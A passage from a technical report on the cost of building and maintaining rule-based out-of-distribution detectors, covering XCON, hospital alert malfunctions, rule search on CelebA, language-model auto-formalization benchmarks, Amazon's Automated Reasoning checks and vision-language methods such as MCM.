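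Three minutes per entry is enough to copy a value from a regulation but not to settle a disagreement between experts. The average ONTOCOM project took about an hour per entity, if its 5.3 months were person-months of 160 hours. At that rate, 10,000 entries would take 10,000 hours, or five years for one person. The ONTOCOM formula, with normal drivers and the initial value of A, gives 9.9 person-months, or about 1,600 hours, because its effort per entity falls as projects grow. The writing alone could therefore take between 500 and 10,000 hours.

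If one entry in 20 has exceptions that need half an hour of discussion with an expert, that adds 250 hours. If two of the ten attributes vary within a class, as the colour of bananas does, people have to label them in each photograph. With 100 training photographs per class, that means 200,000 labels, which take about 278 hours at five seconds each.

The detectors also have to be very accurate, because their errors add up. If at most 1% of ordinary images may get a wrong attribute, each of the ten attribute detectors has to be right 99.9% of the time, assuming independent errors. To confirm this with 95% confidence, each detector has to classify about 3,000 test images without a mistake. Labelling those images for all ten detectors would take only about 42 hours. Reaching the required accuracy is harder, and may be impossible for some attributes.

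### Borrowing rules instead of writing them

Much of this knowledge may already be formalized. The primate rules came from WordNet and took almost no work to write. ImageNet links each of its more than 21,000 classes to a WordNet concept, so a script could produce similar rules for all of them.

But the detector built on the primate rules did worse than the same networks without rules, and feature-based methods beat both. Because the facts from WordNet were correct and the false alarms came from errors in the concept detectors, this result is weak evidence against borrowing facts. It does show that saving the work of writing rules doesn't reduce the work of building accurate concept detectors.

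Borrowed knowledge may also be about the wrong things. The WordNet links record that a gibbon is an ape, but not what colour it is, so rules made from them could not flag a blue gibbon. Extracted knowledge graphs cost little per statement, but a politician's birthplace is no use for checking a photograph. Someone still has to find the statements about visible properties and match their vocabulary to that of the detectors.

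Reuse has mostly been disappointing in other projects. Of the ontologies that Simperl and colleagues studied, 60% included parts of existing ones, and these parts supplied half of their entities on average. But projects that reused a larger share took hardly less effort. Most of the people interviewed reported major difficulty translating and modifying the reused parts, which used up the time they had hoped to save.

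In the Halo pilot, Cycorp imported thousands of existing concepts from Cyc, and its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as those of the other two teams. Cycorp could not show that the extra knowledge helped, and its system ran more slowly. AURA's library of general concepts is more encouraging because newcomers could build on it after 20 hours of training, but Gunning and colleagues did not test how well newcomers would have done without the library.

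Reusing an existing source seems most promising when it already lists the right classes and the visible properties that the check needs. Traffic regulations list both, and someone can copy the relevant entries in an afternoon.

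## The cost of keeping a knowledge base correct

Somebody has to keep a knowledge base correct for as long as the system runs. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account of expert systems at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Polit writes that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Nobody seems to have published maintenance figures for an OOD detector, and recent figures for any rule-based AI system are scarce. The most detailed records come from DEC in the 1980s and from American hospitals.

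### How correct rules go wrong

Rules become outdated when the domain changes. The traffic-sign rules, for instance, become outdated when the regulations they copy change. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that amendments and repeals come at irregular and unpredictable intervals. They add that the resulting problems have limited the practical use of programs based on law.

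A rule can also fail because its vocabulary changes, even if the facts stay the same. Suppose the detectors report code numbers, with 14 for "stop sign" and 3 for "red". If a new version of the sign classifier reports stop signs as 44 and nobody updates the rule, the "if" part is never true. Every input, including a blue stop sign, would satisfy the rule, and the driver might never notice that it had stopped working. If the colour detector's code for red changes instead, the "then" part is never true, and the system rejects every ordinary stop sign, which the driver would notice almost immediately.

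New rules can conflict with old ones. Suppose one engineer writes a rule that speed-limit signs are white, and another later adds a rule that temporary speed-limit signs are yellow. Each was right about the signs they had in mind, but together the rules reject every temporary speed-limit sign.

Finally, a concept detector's output can change while the rules stay true, for example if engineers retrain it or a new camera shows colours differently. Any mistake by the colour detector alone breaks a traffic-sign rule, so if its accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 99.9% to 99%, the false alarms it causes on the 12,630 test signs would rise from about 13 to about 126.

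### A redesigned stop sign

Suppose the authorities make new stop signs orange but leave the red ones up until they wear out. If the colour detector has no output for orange, it might report some of the new signs as red and others as yellow. The system would then reject the signs reported as yellow and accept the rest only because the detector got their colour wrong.

At first, the rejections are arguably right, because the process that generated the training data never produced an orange stop sign and nobody knows how well the classifier handles one. The rejections become false alarms once the engineers have trained the classifier on the new signs and want the car to obey them.

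An engineer can edit the rule in a minute to allow red or orange stop signs, but the edit has no effect until the colour detector can recognise orange. Somebody has to photograph the new signs, add an orange output to the detector and retrain it. They also have to label the colour of the stop sign in each photograph by hand, because the class "stop sign" no longer determines the colour.

The retrained detector may then cause false alarms for other signs. It may now report orange for a faded red sign or a yellow one at sunset, which breaks the rule for that sign's class. The engineers therefore have to test all 43 classes again, although only one sign changed. When the last red stop sign is gone, somebody should also remove "red" from the rule, or the system will keep accepting a design that no longer exists.

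If the new colour were one that the detector could already recognise, such as yellow, editing the rule might be enough. But if the detector had learned to output red whenever it recognised the sign, it would still report red for the new signs, and the system would reject them as soon as the engineer removed "red" from the rule. A weighted rule would do less harm, but its weight would still be based on the old signs until somebody refitted it.

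### XCON and its thousands of changes a year

DEC's expert system XCON checked customers' orders for VAX-11 computers and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it and delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules. DEC's maintenance group was mostly engineers who were not AI experts, and none of them knew the language the rules were written in. Polit reports that they needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over. By then, XCON had about 1,000 rules.

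*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 changed rules a year, or 12 every working day. If each change had taken eight hours, the time it took to write a rule for the medical system PUFF, the changes would have kept about 12 people busy full-time. This is only a rough estimate, because many changes were probably much quicker than writing a new rule.

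If changing a rule costs as much as writing one, and half of a system's rules change every year, then every two years of maintenance cost as much as writing the original rules. At that rate, Polit's view that maintenance is the largest cost is plausible.

A rule for putting a disk drive into a cabinet shows why the changes were difficult. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes, translates the rule into English. It has 14 conditions. One excludes five specific computer models, and another excludes a particular type of cabinet. Others check that the program has already placed certain other disks and has not yet connected this one. When DEC launched a new computer, somebody had to decide whether to add it to the excluded models, and a change to the rules for other disks could affect when this rule applied.

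XCON still worked satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues report that it was becoming harder to change. DEC therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. It also set up a programme to train people to maintain its expert systems, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By September 1988, XCON had 10,129 rules.

This work may well have been worthwhile. According to the University of Auckland notes, DEC claimed that XCON saved it around $40 million a year by preventing mistakes in orders.

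XCON's maintenance burden is probably close to the worst case for an OOD detector. DEC kept launching products, whereas traffic signs rarely change, and the stop-sign rule doesn't depend on what any other rule has done. A factory that changes its packaging every few months would be more like DEC. Its inspection rules might be simple, but it would have to edit them often and might also need new training photographs each time.

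### Hospital alerts that stopped working

Hospitals use rule-based alerts to remind doctors about tests and treatments. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures of such alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. To estimate how many alerts each failure had suppressed or added, they fitted a linear model to data from the periods when the alert worked normally.

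| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | the drug's code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | a software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | a few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | a drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

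Amiodarone is a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, so the hospital wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule that triggers the reminder alerts. Patients who already took the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The rule also applies only after a patient has taken the drug for a year, so the change had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Wright discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. The team fixed it the next day.

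The researchers then plotted the daily number of alerts for all 201 active rules, and the lead-test alert stood out. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match, so the rule could never apply. The staff's manual change log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Someone had eventually removed the extra conditions, again without recording it.

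The antiplatelet failure most resembles a faulty concept detector. The rule was correct, but after a server restarted, the classification service stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, so the system recommended antiplatelet drugs for heart patients already taking one. Doctors complained almost immediately, but finding the cause took weeks because the fault was outside the rule.

Four cases from one hospital can't show how common such failures are. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee hospital software, and 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Changes to codes or data fields had contributed at 18 sites. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns across different organisations and record systems, including trouble after updates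 to code sets. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving the way a patient takes a drug, some with false alerts and others with missing alerts.

### Finding a rule that has stopped working

In the survey, 24 of the 29 officers had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine from ongoing testing. Users complain about false alarms but rarely notice a missing alert. An OOD detector has the same problem. Passengers would notice if a car rejected every stop sign, but would have no reason to suspect that it had stopped checking the signs' colour.

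Plotting the number of alarms would work less well for an OOD detector than it did for the hospital. The lead-test alert should have appeared about 208 times a day, so its absence was obvious on a graph. The traffic-sign rules together rejected at most 0.13% of ordinary signs, an average of at most one rejection per rule for every 33,000 signs. At that rate, about 100,000 ordinary signs would have to pass without an alarm from a particular rule before an engineer could be 95% confident that the rule had stopped working.

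Testing the system on images with known answers would be quicker. For each of the 43 classes, the engineers could keep one ordinary photograph that the system should accept and one edited to the wrong colour that it should reject. Running these 86 images through the detectors and the rules after every change would catch both code changes described earlier, provided that the detectors normally read the images correctly. The engineers would also need to update the images when a sign changes.

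Wright and colleagues recommend this kind of regression testing, which checks that existing rules still work after a change elsewhere. They also recommend that someone other than the rule's author run the tests. Such precautions add to the cost of upkeep. Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018) list 47 such practices in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* and acknowledge that not every organisation has the staff and resources to follow them all.

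### Adding, changing and deleting rules

The main argument for formal rules is that an engineer can read them, check them for contradictions and edit them without retraining networks that already work. Kirchheim and colleagues support this with the version of LogicOOD that adds a detector for whether an image shows the right kind of object. Adding the detector raised AUROC by 0.09 points on signs, 2.16 on primates and 1.40 on fruit, without changing the existing networks.

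This is good evidence that additions are easy, although much of the gain probably came from the example OOD images used to train the new detector. The experiment didn't involve correcting or deleting a rule, or replacing a detector. The hospital's experience suggests that readable rules are easier to repair than to monitor. The amiodarone rule took a day to fix, but apparently nobody had compared its drug code with the current one in the previous 39 months, although anyone could have done so.

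Kirchheim and colleagues also argue that adding detectors and constraints makes the system "increasingly unusable but not increasingly unsafe", because a new constraint can never make a rejected state valid. Whether this is reassuring depends on what happens after a rejection. A system that sorts photographs for an archive can set the rejected ones aside for a person to check. A car must act immediately, and it could cause a crash either by ignoring a rejected stop sign or by braking hard for it. The operator might then turn the check off, which would also remove the car's protection against real OOD inputs.

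False alarms can also do harm directly. A doctor who followed the faulty antiplatelet alert might have prescribed a second drug to a patient already taking one. A system that raises false alarms therefore seems "unusable but not unsafe" only when it can stop or hand over to a person without much harm or disruption.

Deleting a rule, unlike adding one, can only make more states valid. If an engineer deleted the stop-sign rule because it was outdated, all 40 combinations of colour and shape would be valid for stop signs, and the number of valid states would rise from 43 to 82. A blue triangle classified as a stop sign would then pass the check.

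The guarantee about additions doesn't cover most maintenance, which consists of corrections that remove one constraint and add another. It also doesn't cover weighted rules, because refitting the weights after adding a rule can change the weights of existing rules. An input that the system used to reject may then fall below the rejection threshold.

Ripple-down rules, a method from Compton and colleagues, limit side effects by leaving existing rules unchanged and adding each correction as a local exception. In the stop-sign example, the engineer would add an exception that applies only when the rule rejects an orange octagon, without changing the rules for other signs. But the outdated rule would also remain, exceptions could accumulate over the years, and engineers would have to apply any change of vocabulary to all of them. Such corrections would not have helped with the silent hospital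 alerts either, because somebody has to notice a mistake before adding an exception for it.

When the state space is small, an engineer can also list the valid states before and after each edit and compare the lists. Allowing stop signs to be orange as well as red should add exactly one state. If the new list has dozens of extra states, the edit has probably removed the rule instead of extending it.

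## Rules learned from data or written by language models

Most of the costs described so far are for people's time, but software might be able to write the rules instead. One option is to search labelled data for rules that separate ordinary inputs from OOD ones, as Kirchheim and Ortmeier did for the CelebA faces. Another is auto-formalization, in which a language model translates a written description of the domain into logical formulas.

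### A search through 702 candidate rules

Kirchheim and Ortmeier had no regulations to copy for faces, so they listed candidate rules and had an algorithm choose among them. They picked 14 of the 40 CelebA attributes. A rule could be a single attribute ("everyone is young") or an implication between two, and either attribute could be negated. This gave 702 candidates. Testing every possible set of them would take 2⁷⁰² evaluations, a number with 212 digits, so the algorithm goes through the list only once:

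1. Start with no rules and a baseline AUROC.
2. Add the next candidate to the current set.
3. Fit the weights of the enlarged set to the training faces.
4. Measure the AUROC on validation images, which include both faces and OOD images.
5. Keep the candidate if the AUROC rises by more than one percentage point. Otherwise drop it and move on.

The search is fairly cheap, but it may miss the best set. The algorithm never returns to a rule it has dropped, even one that would work well with a rule it adds later, so a different order of candidates could give a different result. On CelebA it kept five:

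- Everyone is young.
- Anyone wearing heavy makeup has grey hair.
- Anyone wearing lipstick has grey hair.
- Anyone wearing lipstick has no beard.
- Anyone who is not male has no beard.

The two rules about grey hair are plainly false. The algorithm kept them because they raised the AUROC, which a false rule can do if faces and OOD images break it at different rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the detectors report heavy makeup without grey hair for 40% of the faces but only 5% of the OOD images. An input that satisfies the makeup rule is then more likely to be OOD than one that breaks it. Used alone and reversed, the rule has an AUROC of ½ × (1 + 0.95 − 0.60), or 67.5%.

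Fitting can reverse a rule by giving it a negative weight. Kirchheim and Ortmeier don't report the CelebA weights, so we can't tell whether this happened to the makeup rule. The weights also depend on each other, since the same people often wear both makeup and lipstick.

Readers need a rule's weight to interpret it, which weakens one of the main arguments for rules, that people can read them. An engineer who sees only the rule "anyone wearing heavy makeup has grey hair" can't tell whether the system treats faces with heavy makeup as suspicious or normal.

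Without the minimum gain of one percentage point, the search kept 40 rules and overfitted, meaning that the rules suited the images used in the search better than new ones. Some of the 702 candidates will raise the AUROC slightly by luck, and a search with no minimum keeps those too. Raising the minimum reduced overfitting up to a point, after which performance fell.

The result also depends on the OOD images used in the search. The main search used photographs of textures. Kirchheim and Ortmeier then repeated the search with each of their OOD test sets and tested the resulting rules, combined with Mahalanobis distance, on the other sets. The combination usually beat Mahalanobis distance alone, but not when the search had used Gaussian noise. The attribute networks probably assign much the same combination of attributes to most noise images, and rules that detect that combination may not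 work on other OOD images.

The use of textures also slightly favors the MLN in the comparison on faces. Kirchheim and Ortmeier list the MLN among the detectors that train without OOD examples, which is true of its weights, but its rules were chosen partly with OOD images. The ensemble and Mahalanobis distance used no OOD images.

They also warn that the search can build discrimination into a detector. If the last rule on the list has a positive weight, a woman with a beard gets a higher outlier score. They argue that such a bias is easier to find and correct in a written rule than in a neural network. This seems right, but deleting the rule would not fully solve the problem, because the rule about lipstick and beards would still affect some of the same people.

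### Translating descriptions into formulas

Bortolotti and colleagues tested auto-formalization with a benchmark called auto-nesy-bench. It has 18 tasks, including sudoku, the Warcraft routes and the road rules from ROAD-R, each with an English description and a reference formula. They tested 11 models with 8 to 117 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. If a formula had a syntax error, the model received the error message and could try again.

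They score a draft by counting the states it allows. Let TP be the number of states that both the draft and the reference allow, FP the number that only the draft allows, and FN the number that only the reference allows. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The stop-sign rule shows how this works. With three yes-or-no properties (stop sign, red and octagon), the correct rule allows five of the eight states. Here are three faulty drafts:

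| Draft | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly excluded | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs are red | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Stop signs are red octagons, and all red octagons are stop signs | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Nothing is a stop sign | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |

F1 gives every state equal weight, however common it is. The draft saying that all red octagons are stop signs excludes only red octagons that are not stop signs. German traffic law doesn't provide for such signs, so the draft would do no harm. "Nothing is a stop sign" has the same F1 but would make a detector reject every real stop sign.

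The next table shows some of the models. Each figure is an average over all five output formats and two prompt styles, using detailed descriptions. Recall is the share of truly valid states that the draft allows.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Formulas with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.786 | 0.838 | 7.8% |
| gemma4-31b | 0.706 | 0.782 | 3.9% |
| qwen3-32b | 0.655 | 0.712 | 14.4% |
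| qwen3-8b | 0.372 | 0.423 | 30.6% |
| gemma3-27b | 0.040 | 0.164 | 55.6% |

The output format made a large difference to F1. Averaged over the models, formulas written with the Python libraries CPMpy, SymPy and PySAT scored 0.575, 0.549 and 0.453 respectively. DIMACS, a numerical file format for solvers, scored 0.364, and plain-text formulas scored 0.331. DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors despite its low F1, so a formula that a solver accepts may still be wrong.

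In its best configuration, gpt-oss-120b did much better than its average. Using CPMpy, a detailed description and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, it produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas allowed exactly the right states. Two smaller models failed to produce a usable formula for six and seven tasks respectively. The researchers chose each model's configuration by its results on the same benchmark, so results in a new domain may be somewhat worse. But gpt-oss-120b dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

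Performance also varied widely between kinds of problem. The F1 of gpt-oss-120b was 0.963 on puzzles that other researchers had generated from logical formulas, but only 0.324 on a set of 85 combinatorial problems from various sources. A domain expert's description is unlikely to be as tidy as the generated puzzles.

Less detailed descriptions lowered the average F1 across all models from 0.455 to 0.330, so someone still has to describe the domain carefully in words. The models also received the complete list of variables with their meanings. For traffic signs, that would mean telling the model in advance that class, colour and shape matter and which values each can take. Bortolotti and colleagues provided this list to separate writing constraints from identifying concepts, so they did not test the choice of vocabulary.

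### What a wrong formula would do to an OOD detector

Bortolotti and colleagues put the drafted formulas into semantic probabilistic layers, which force a network's predictions to obey the formulas. They did not test OOD detection, but we can infer how the same errors would affect a detector. A formula that is too strict would cause false alarms by excluding states that ordinary inputs have, and one that is too permissive would let OOD inputs through.

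In their most extreme failure, qwen3-8b wrote a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid states on a visual logic task. The layer's F1 on the task fell only from 0.81 to 0.70. A layer always has to output some state, and even a wrong state can have many correct labels. A strict OOD check would instead reject any input whose detected state the formula rules out. If ordinary inputs were spread evenly over the valid states and the detectors read them correctly, a check using this formula would reject 98% of them.

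A formula that allows too many states would also do more harm in a detector. On the Warcraft task, the formula that gpt-oss-120b wrote allowed 1.75 times as many states as the reference, but the layer's F1 fell by only 0.03. The researchers suggest that the network learned to avoid the invalid states from the training data. That helps on familiar inputs, but any OOD input whose state is among the extra ones would pass the check.

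Recall was generally higher than precision, which suggests that the models tend to write permissive formulas. In OOD detection, rules that are too permissive are harder to notice than rules that are too strict. Someone who runs a draft on ordinary photographs will soon notice a rule that rejects all the stop signs. They could drop it, as the ROAD-R researchers dropped rules that contradicted their labels, or fit a weight that makes it harmless. But finding a missing rule requires examples that the system should reject, such as photographs edited to make stop signs blue.

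### Checking that a formula means what the sentence means

*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that human annotation was always the expensive part of formal logic, and that a language model can now do it. The model proposes formulas, an inference engine checks their consistency, and the model revises any that conflict. This check would catch a draft in which stop signs are both red and blue, but it would miss a false formula that conflicts with no other, such as one stating that stop signs are blue.

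Checking the meaning is harder, and *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a review of such methods, calls it an open challenge. Solvers give rigorous feedback on only part of the problem. Language models can judge the whole meaning, but their judgments are not guaranteed to be correct.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a formal grammar of English to derive possible readings of the sentence independently, then checks whether the draft formula is logically equivalent to one of them. If the check is inconclusive, it abstains. A formula could still pass when it expresses a reading the writer didn't intend. For example, "All the signs are not red" can mean that no sign is red or that at least one isn't.

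*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses such ambiguity. Its system, VERIMED, translates a requirement into several formulas. If a solver finds that the formulas are not equivalent, the requirement is probably ambiguous and someone should clarify it. This seems a good use of a reviewer's time, although the check would miss a mistake that all the translations share.

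### Amazon's checks on chatbot answers

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, already sells a service that turns documents into logic, although it checks text instead of images. The service, called Automated Reasoning checks, translates a company's policy into formulas and checks a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes how it works and is by An, Bayless and colleagues, all but one of whom are at AWS.

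In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and the discount falls to 25% if they use credits, which cost 60 cents each and count as a dollar. Tax adds 10%. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough, and the chatbot says no. That is correct without credits, when the visit costs $35.75, but the solver finds that a senior who uses 15 credits pays about $35.34. The service reports that the answer is consistent with the policy but doesn't follow from it, and gives one case where $35.40 is enough and one where it isn't.

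The answers must also be translated into logic, and this step can go wrong too. By default, three language models translate each answer separately, and the service gives a verdict only if their translations agree. The researchers tested the service on 563 answers to questions about written policies, three times each, with no human review of the drafted policies.

| System | Soundness | Valid answers approved | Accuracy |
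|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| The same with a single translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Three language models as judges | 98.2% | 32.4% | 52.9% |

Soundness here is 100% minus the share of all verdicts that are wrong approvals. A system that never approved anything would have perfect soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the score. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 (about 5.6%) were wrong. An and colleagues consider the low approval rate acceptable because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service judged valid from 9% to 46%.

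AWS's marketing is harder to interpret. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. The closest result in the paper is a soundness of 99.4%. The same configuration scored 42.4% on accuracy as usually defined, which is the share of all verdicts that are right.

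There does not seem to be an independent test of the service. Outsiders can't repeat the company's test exactly because the extended dataset isn't public. An and colleagues made most of the dataset's wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones, and they note that these may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service might accept the claim. The service also can't tell whether an answer is off-topic. The traffic-sign rules have a similar gap when a picture contains no sign.

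### The work that remains

The clearest saving is in the time needed to draft rules. In one test, Amazon's system turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules. The newcomer in Project Halo needed 6.8 hours per page to enter a biology textbook by hand, and at that rate 274 pages would take about 1,860 hours. The documents and the quality of the results differ too much for an exact comparison, but the saving must be large.

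Somebody still has to review the drafted rules. Reading 1,467 rules at an assumed five minutes each would take about 122 hours, not counting time to check how they interact. An and colleagues report that vetting the refund policy of one airline, Ryanair, took several person-hours. The model had missed an exception elsewhere in the document, so two of its rules conflicted. One denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while the other granted them to passengers who had been denied boarding. The policy was also unclear about whether passengers who travelled after a long delay could claim. On 62 test items, vetting raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%.

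Software can do some of this work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools that improve a policy using tests the customer has written. But the customer must still know the right answers to those tests, and no software can decide what an unclear refund policy was meant to say.

Language models can also draft the properties that rules use. In *PL-Guard* (2026), which checks chatbot answers against a safety policy, a language model writes both the rules and their properties, such as whether a request is harmful. For images, a language model could easily propose properties that a detector can't reliably judge. For example, a model that knows about traffic signs might propose a rule about their reflective coating, which a detector could hardly judge from a picture of 32 × 32 pixels.

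Text inputs may not need specially trained concept detectors. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks documents against an organisation's policies, turns each property in its rules into a true-or-false question for a language model, but the answers can be wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) traces 41 errors by NSVIF, a checker that tests whether a chatbot has followed its instructions. In 24 cases, the language model had altered the text it was supposed to check. Most of the other errors came from misjudging whether the text met a constraint, and only one came from extracting a constraint that wasn't in the instructions.

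For images, more rules usually mean more detectors. The 274-page document produced 1,968 variables. If each variable needed its own detector, and the detectors were each right 99.99% of the time with independent errors, they would all be right for only about 82% of inputs. Few image domains would need so many properties, but when a language model can draft rules at almost no cost, it is tempting to add properties that the detectors can't identify reliably enough.

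The rules also still need upkeep. When a regulation changes, a language model can quickly redraft them, but it may also rename a variable or merge two variables, which could silently disable a rule, as the changed drug code did at the hospital. It seems safer to keep the vocabulary fixed and have the model redraft only the rules. Engineers could then compare the old and new versions using Bortolotti and colleagues' counting method, and review every state that only one version allows.

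## Supplying domain knowledge without formal rules

People can give a detector domain knowledge without writing formulas, by supplying pictures of OOD inputs, the names of the known classes, features from a pretrained network, judgements on single examples, or a collection of documents. This is usually less work than writing rules, but most of these methods provide weaker reasons for a rejection, and none can express a requirement such as "stop signs are red" exactly.

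### Pictures of OOD inputs

The extended version of LogicOOD adds a detector for whether an image shows a traffic sign, and a rule that every input must show one. Kirchheim and colleagues trained this detector on ordinary sign photographs and on auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing overlap with the test images. The table shows the AUROC with and without this detector and the similar detectors for primates and fruit.

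| Version | Signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 86.08% | 73.90% | 74.55% |
| Rules and outlier-trained detector | 99.92% | 89.45% | 99.88% |
| LogicOOD | 99.85% | 92.19% | 98.51% |
| LogicOOD and outlier-trained detector | 99.94% | 94.35% | 99.91% |
| Ensemble, no rules or outliers | 99.77% | 95.89% | 98.19% |

On signs, the rules with the extra detector do better than the full LogicOOD score without it, which raises the question of how much the colour and shape rules still contribute. The main paper has no result for the sign detector alone, but we can estimate one. The extended rules have an AUROC of 99.92%, so by the two-outcome formula, their rejection rate is 99.84 percentage points higher for OOD images than for ordinary ones. Their false alarm rate is 0.13%, so they catch about 99.97% of the OOD images.

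The colour and shape rules alone miss about 28% of the OOD images. The sign detector must therefore catch about 99.9% of those. If it does equally well on the images the rules catch, it would catch about 99.9% of all the OOD images by itself, and the rules would add less than 0.1 percentage points. The same calculation for fruit gives almost the same result.

On these test sets, the original rules are nearly redundant once the system has been trained on some outliers. But the test sets contain unrelated pictures, which a sign detector learns to reject. A blue stop sign is still a traffic sign, so the sign detector would probably accept it, and only the colour rule is designed to catch it.

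Outliers helped less on primates, where even the full system did worse than the ensemble without rules. This was partly because the misclassified primates that the hierarchy rules had rejected stayed rejected.

Collecting outliers takes little expertise. Someone has to gather varied pictures and check that none of them are ordinary inputs. To update the system, they add pictures and retrain one detector. When the detector rejects a picture, it can report only "not a sign", without identifying what is wrong with the picture.

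The main risk, which Li and colleagues found, is that training outliers may not resemble those the system meets later. The traffic-sign experiment was an easy case in this respect because most of the training and test outliers were everyday photographs. Varied outliers can also be hard to obtain, as Han, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection*.

### The names of the classes

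A vision-language model can compare an image with a written description, so a person may only have to supply the names of the known classes. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022), Ming, Cai and colleagues introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), which uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give each image and its text similar feature vectors.

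MCM puts each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a stop sign", and CLIP turns the sentence into a vector. The similarity s_i between the image and class i is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The score is

MCM(x) = max_i [ exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ) ]

Here τ is a temperature, which the researchers set to 1, not the rejection threshold. A low score marks the image as OOD. The formula is the same as MSP, with text similarities in place of logits, and it measures how far the best match stands out from the others. Suppose an ordinary image has similarities of 0.28, 0.16 and 0.16 to three class names, while an OOD image has 0.28, 0.26 and 0.26. The best match is equally close in both cases, but the ordinary image scores 0.361 and the OOD image scores 0.338.

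With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data, MCM reached an average AUROC of 91.49% without training on ImageNet, compared with 93.50% for the energy score on a fine-tuned version of the same CLIP model. MCM scored higher on narrower tasks, reaching 98.66% for 200 bird species and 99.89% for car models. However, the OOD images in these tests were mostly scenes, textures, plants and animals, which are easy to tell from cars.

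The user adds or removes a class by editing the list of names. A rejection comes with little explanation, because the score shows only that no name matched well. MCM would also probably accept a blue stop sign, since "stop sign" is still the best description on the list. The user could add "blue stop sign" as the name of an outlier, but would then need separate entries for green and triangular stop signs, whereas one rule covers all three.

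### Letting a language model guess the outliers

A language model can suggest these extra names. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ask one for classes that look like the known ones, such as three that resemble a horse. They add the suggestions to the list of names and compute the softmax over the whole list. The score is the highest probability among the known classes minus a quarter of the highest probability among the suggested ones.

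In one test, the known classes were birds and the OOD images showed places. With only the bird names, the detector accepted 6.66% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of the birds. Adding the language model's guesses reduced this to 0.37%. That was almost as good as adding the true names of the OOD classes, which reduced it to 0.29% but which nobody would have in practice.

This method needs no OOD images, but the user needs some idea of what the OOD inputs will be like. Cao and colleagues use different prompts for distant classes, similar-looking classes and unseen species of the same kind, and the user has to choose between them. In the version for similar-looking classes, the software compares text to remove suggestions that duplicate a known class. It could miss a synonym, and the detector might then reject ordinary images of the known class.

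### Similar classes and sensitive wording

Lee, Chen and Wu (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that earlier text-based methods focused on OOD classes very different from the known ones (far-OOD) and may have become worse at detecting similar ones (near-OOD). Their method uses a language model to name the broader groups that the known classes belong to and to describe typical backgrounds. It then subtracts the background vectors from the group vectors and uses the result to select outlier names from WordNet.

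After further training on a few images per class, the method averages 97.67% AUROC on the usual ImageNet benchmark but only 83.04% on a near-OOD benchmark. The second benchmark also includes familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, so similar classes may explain only part of the drop. The gap is still large for a method designed to handle both.

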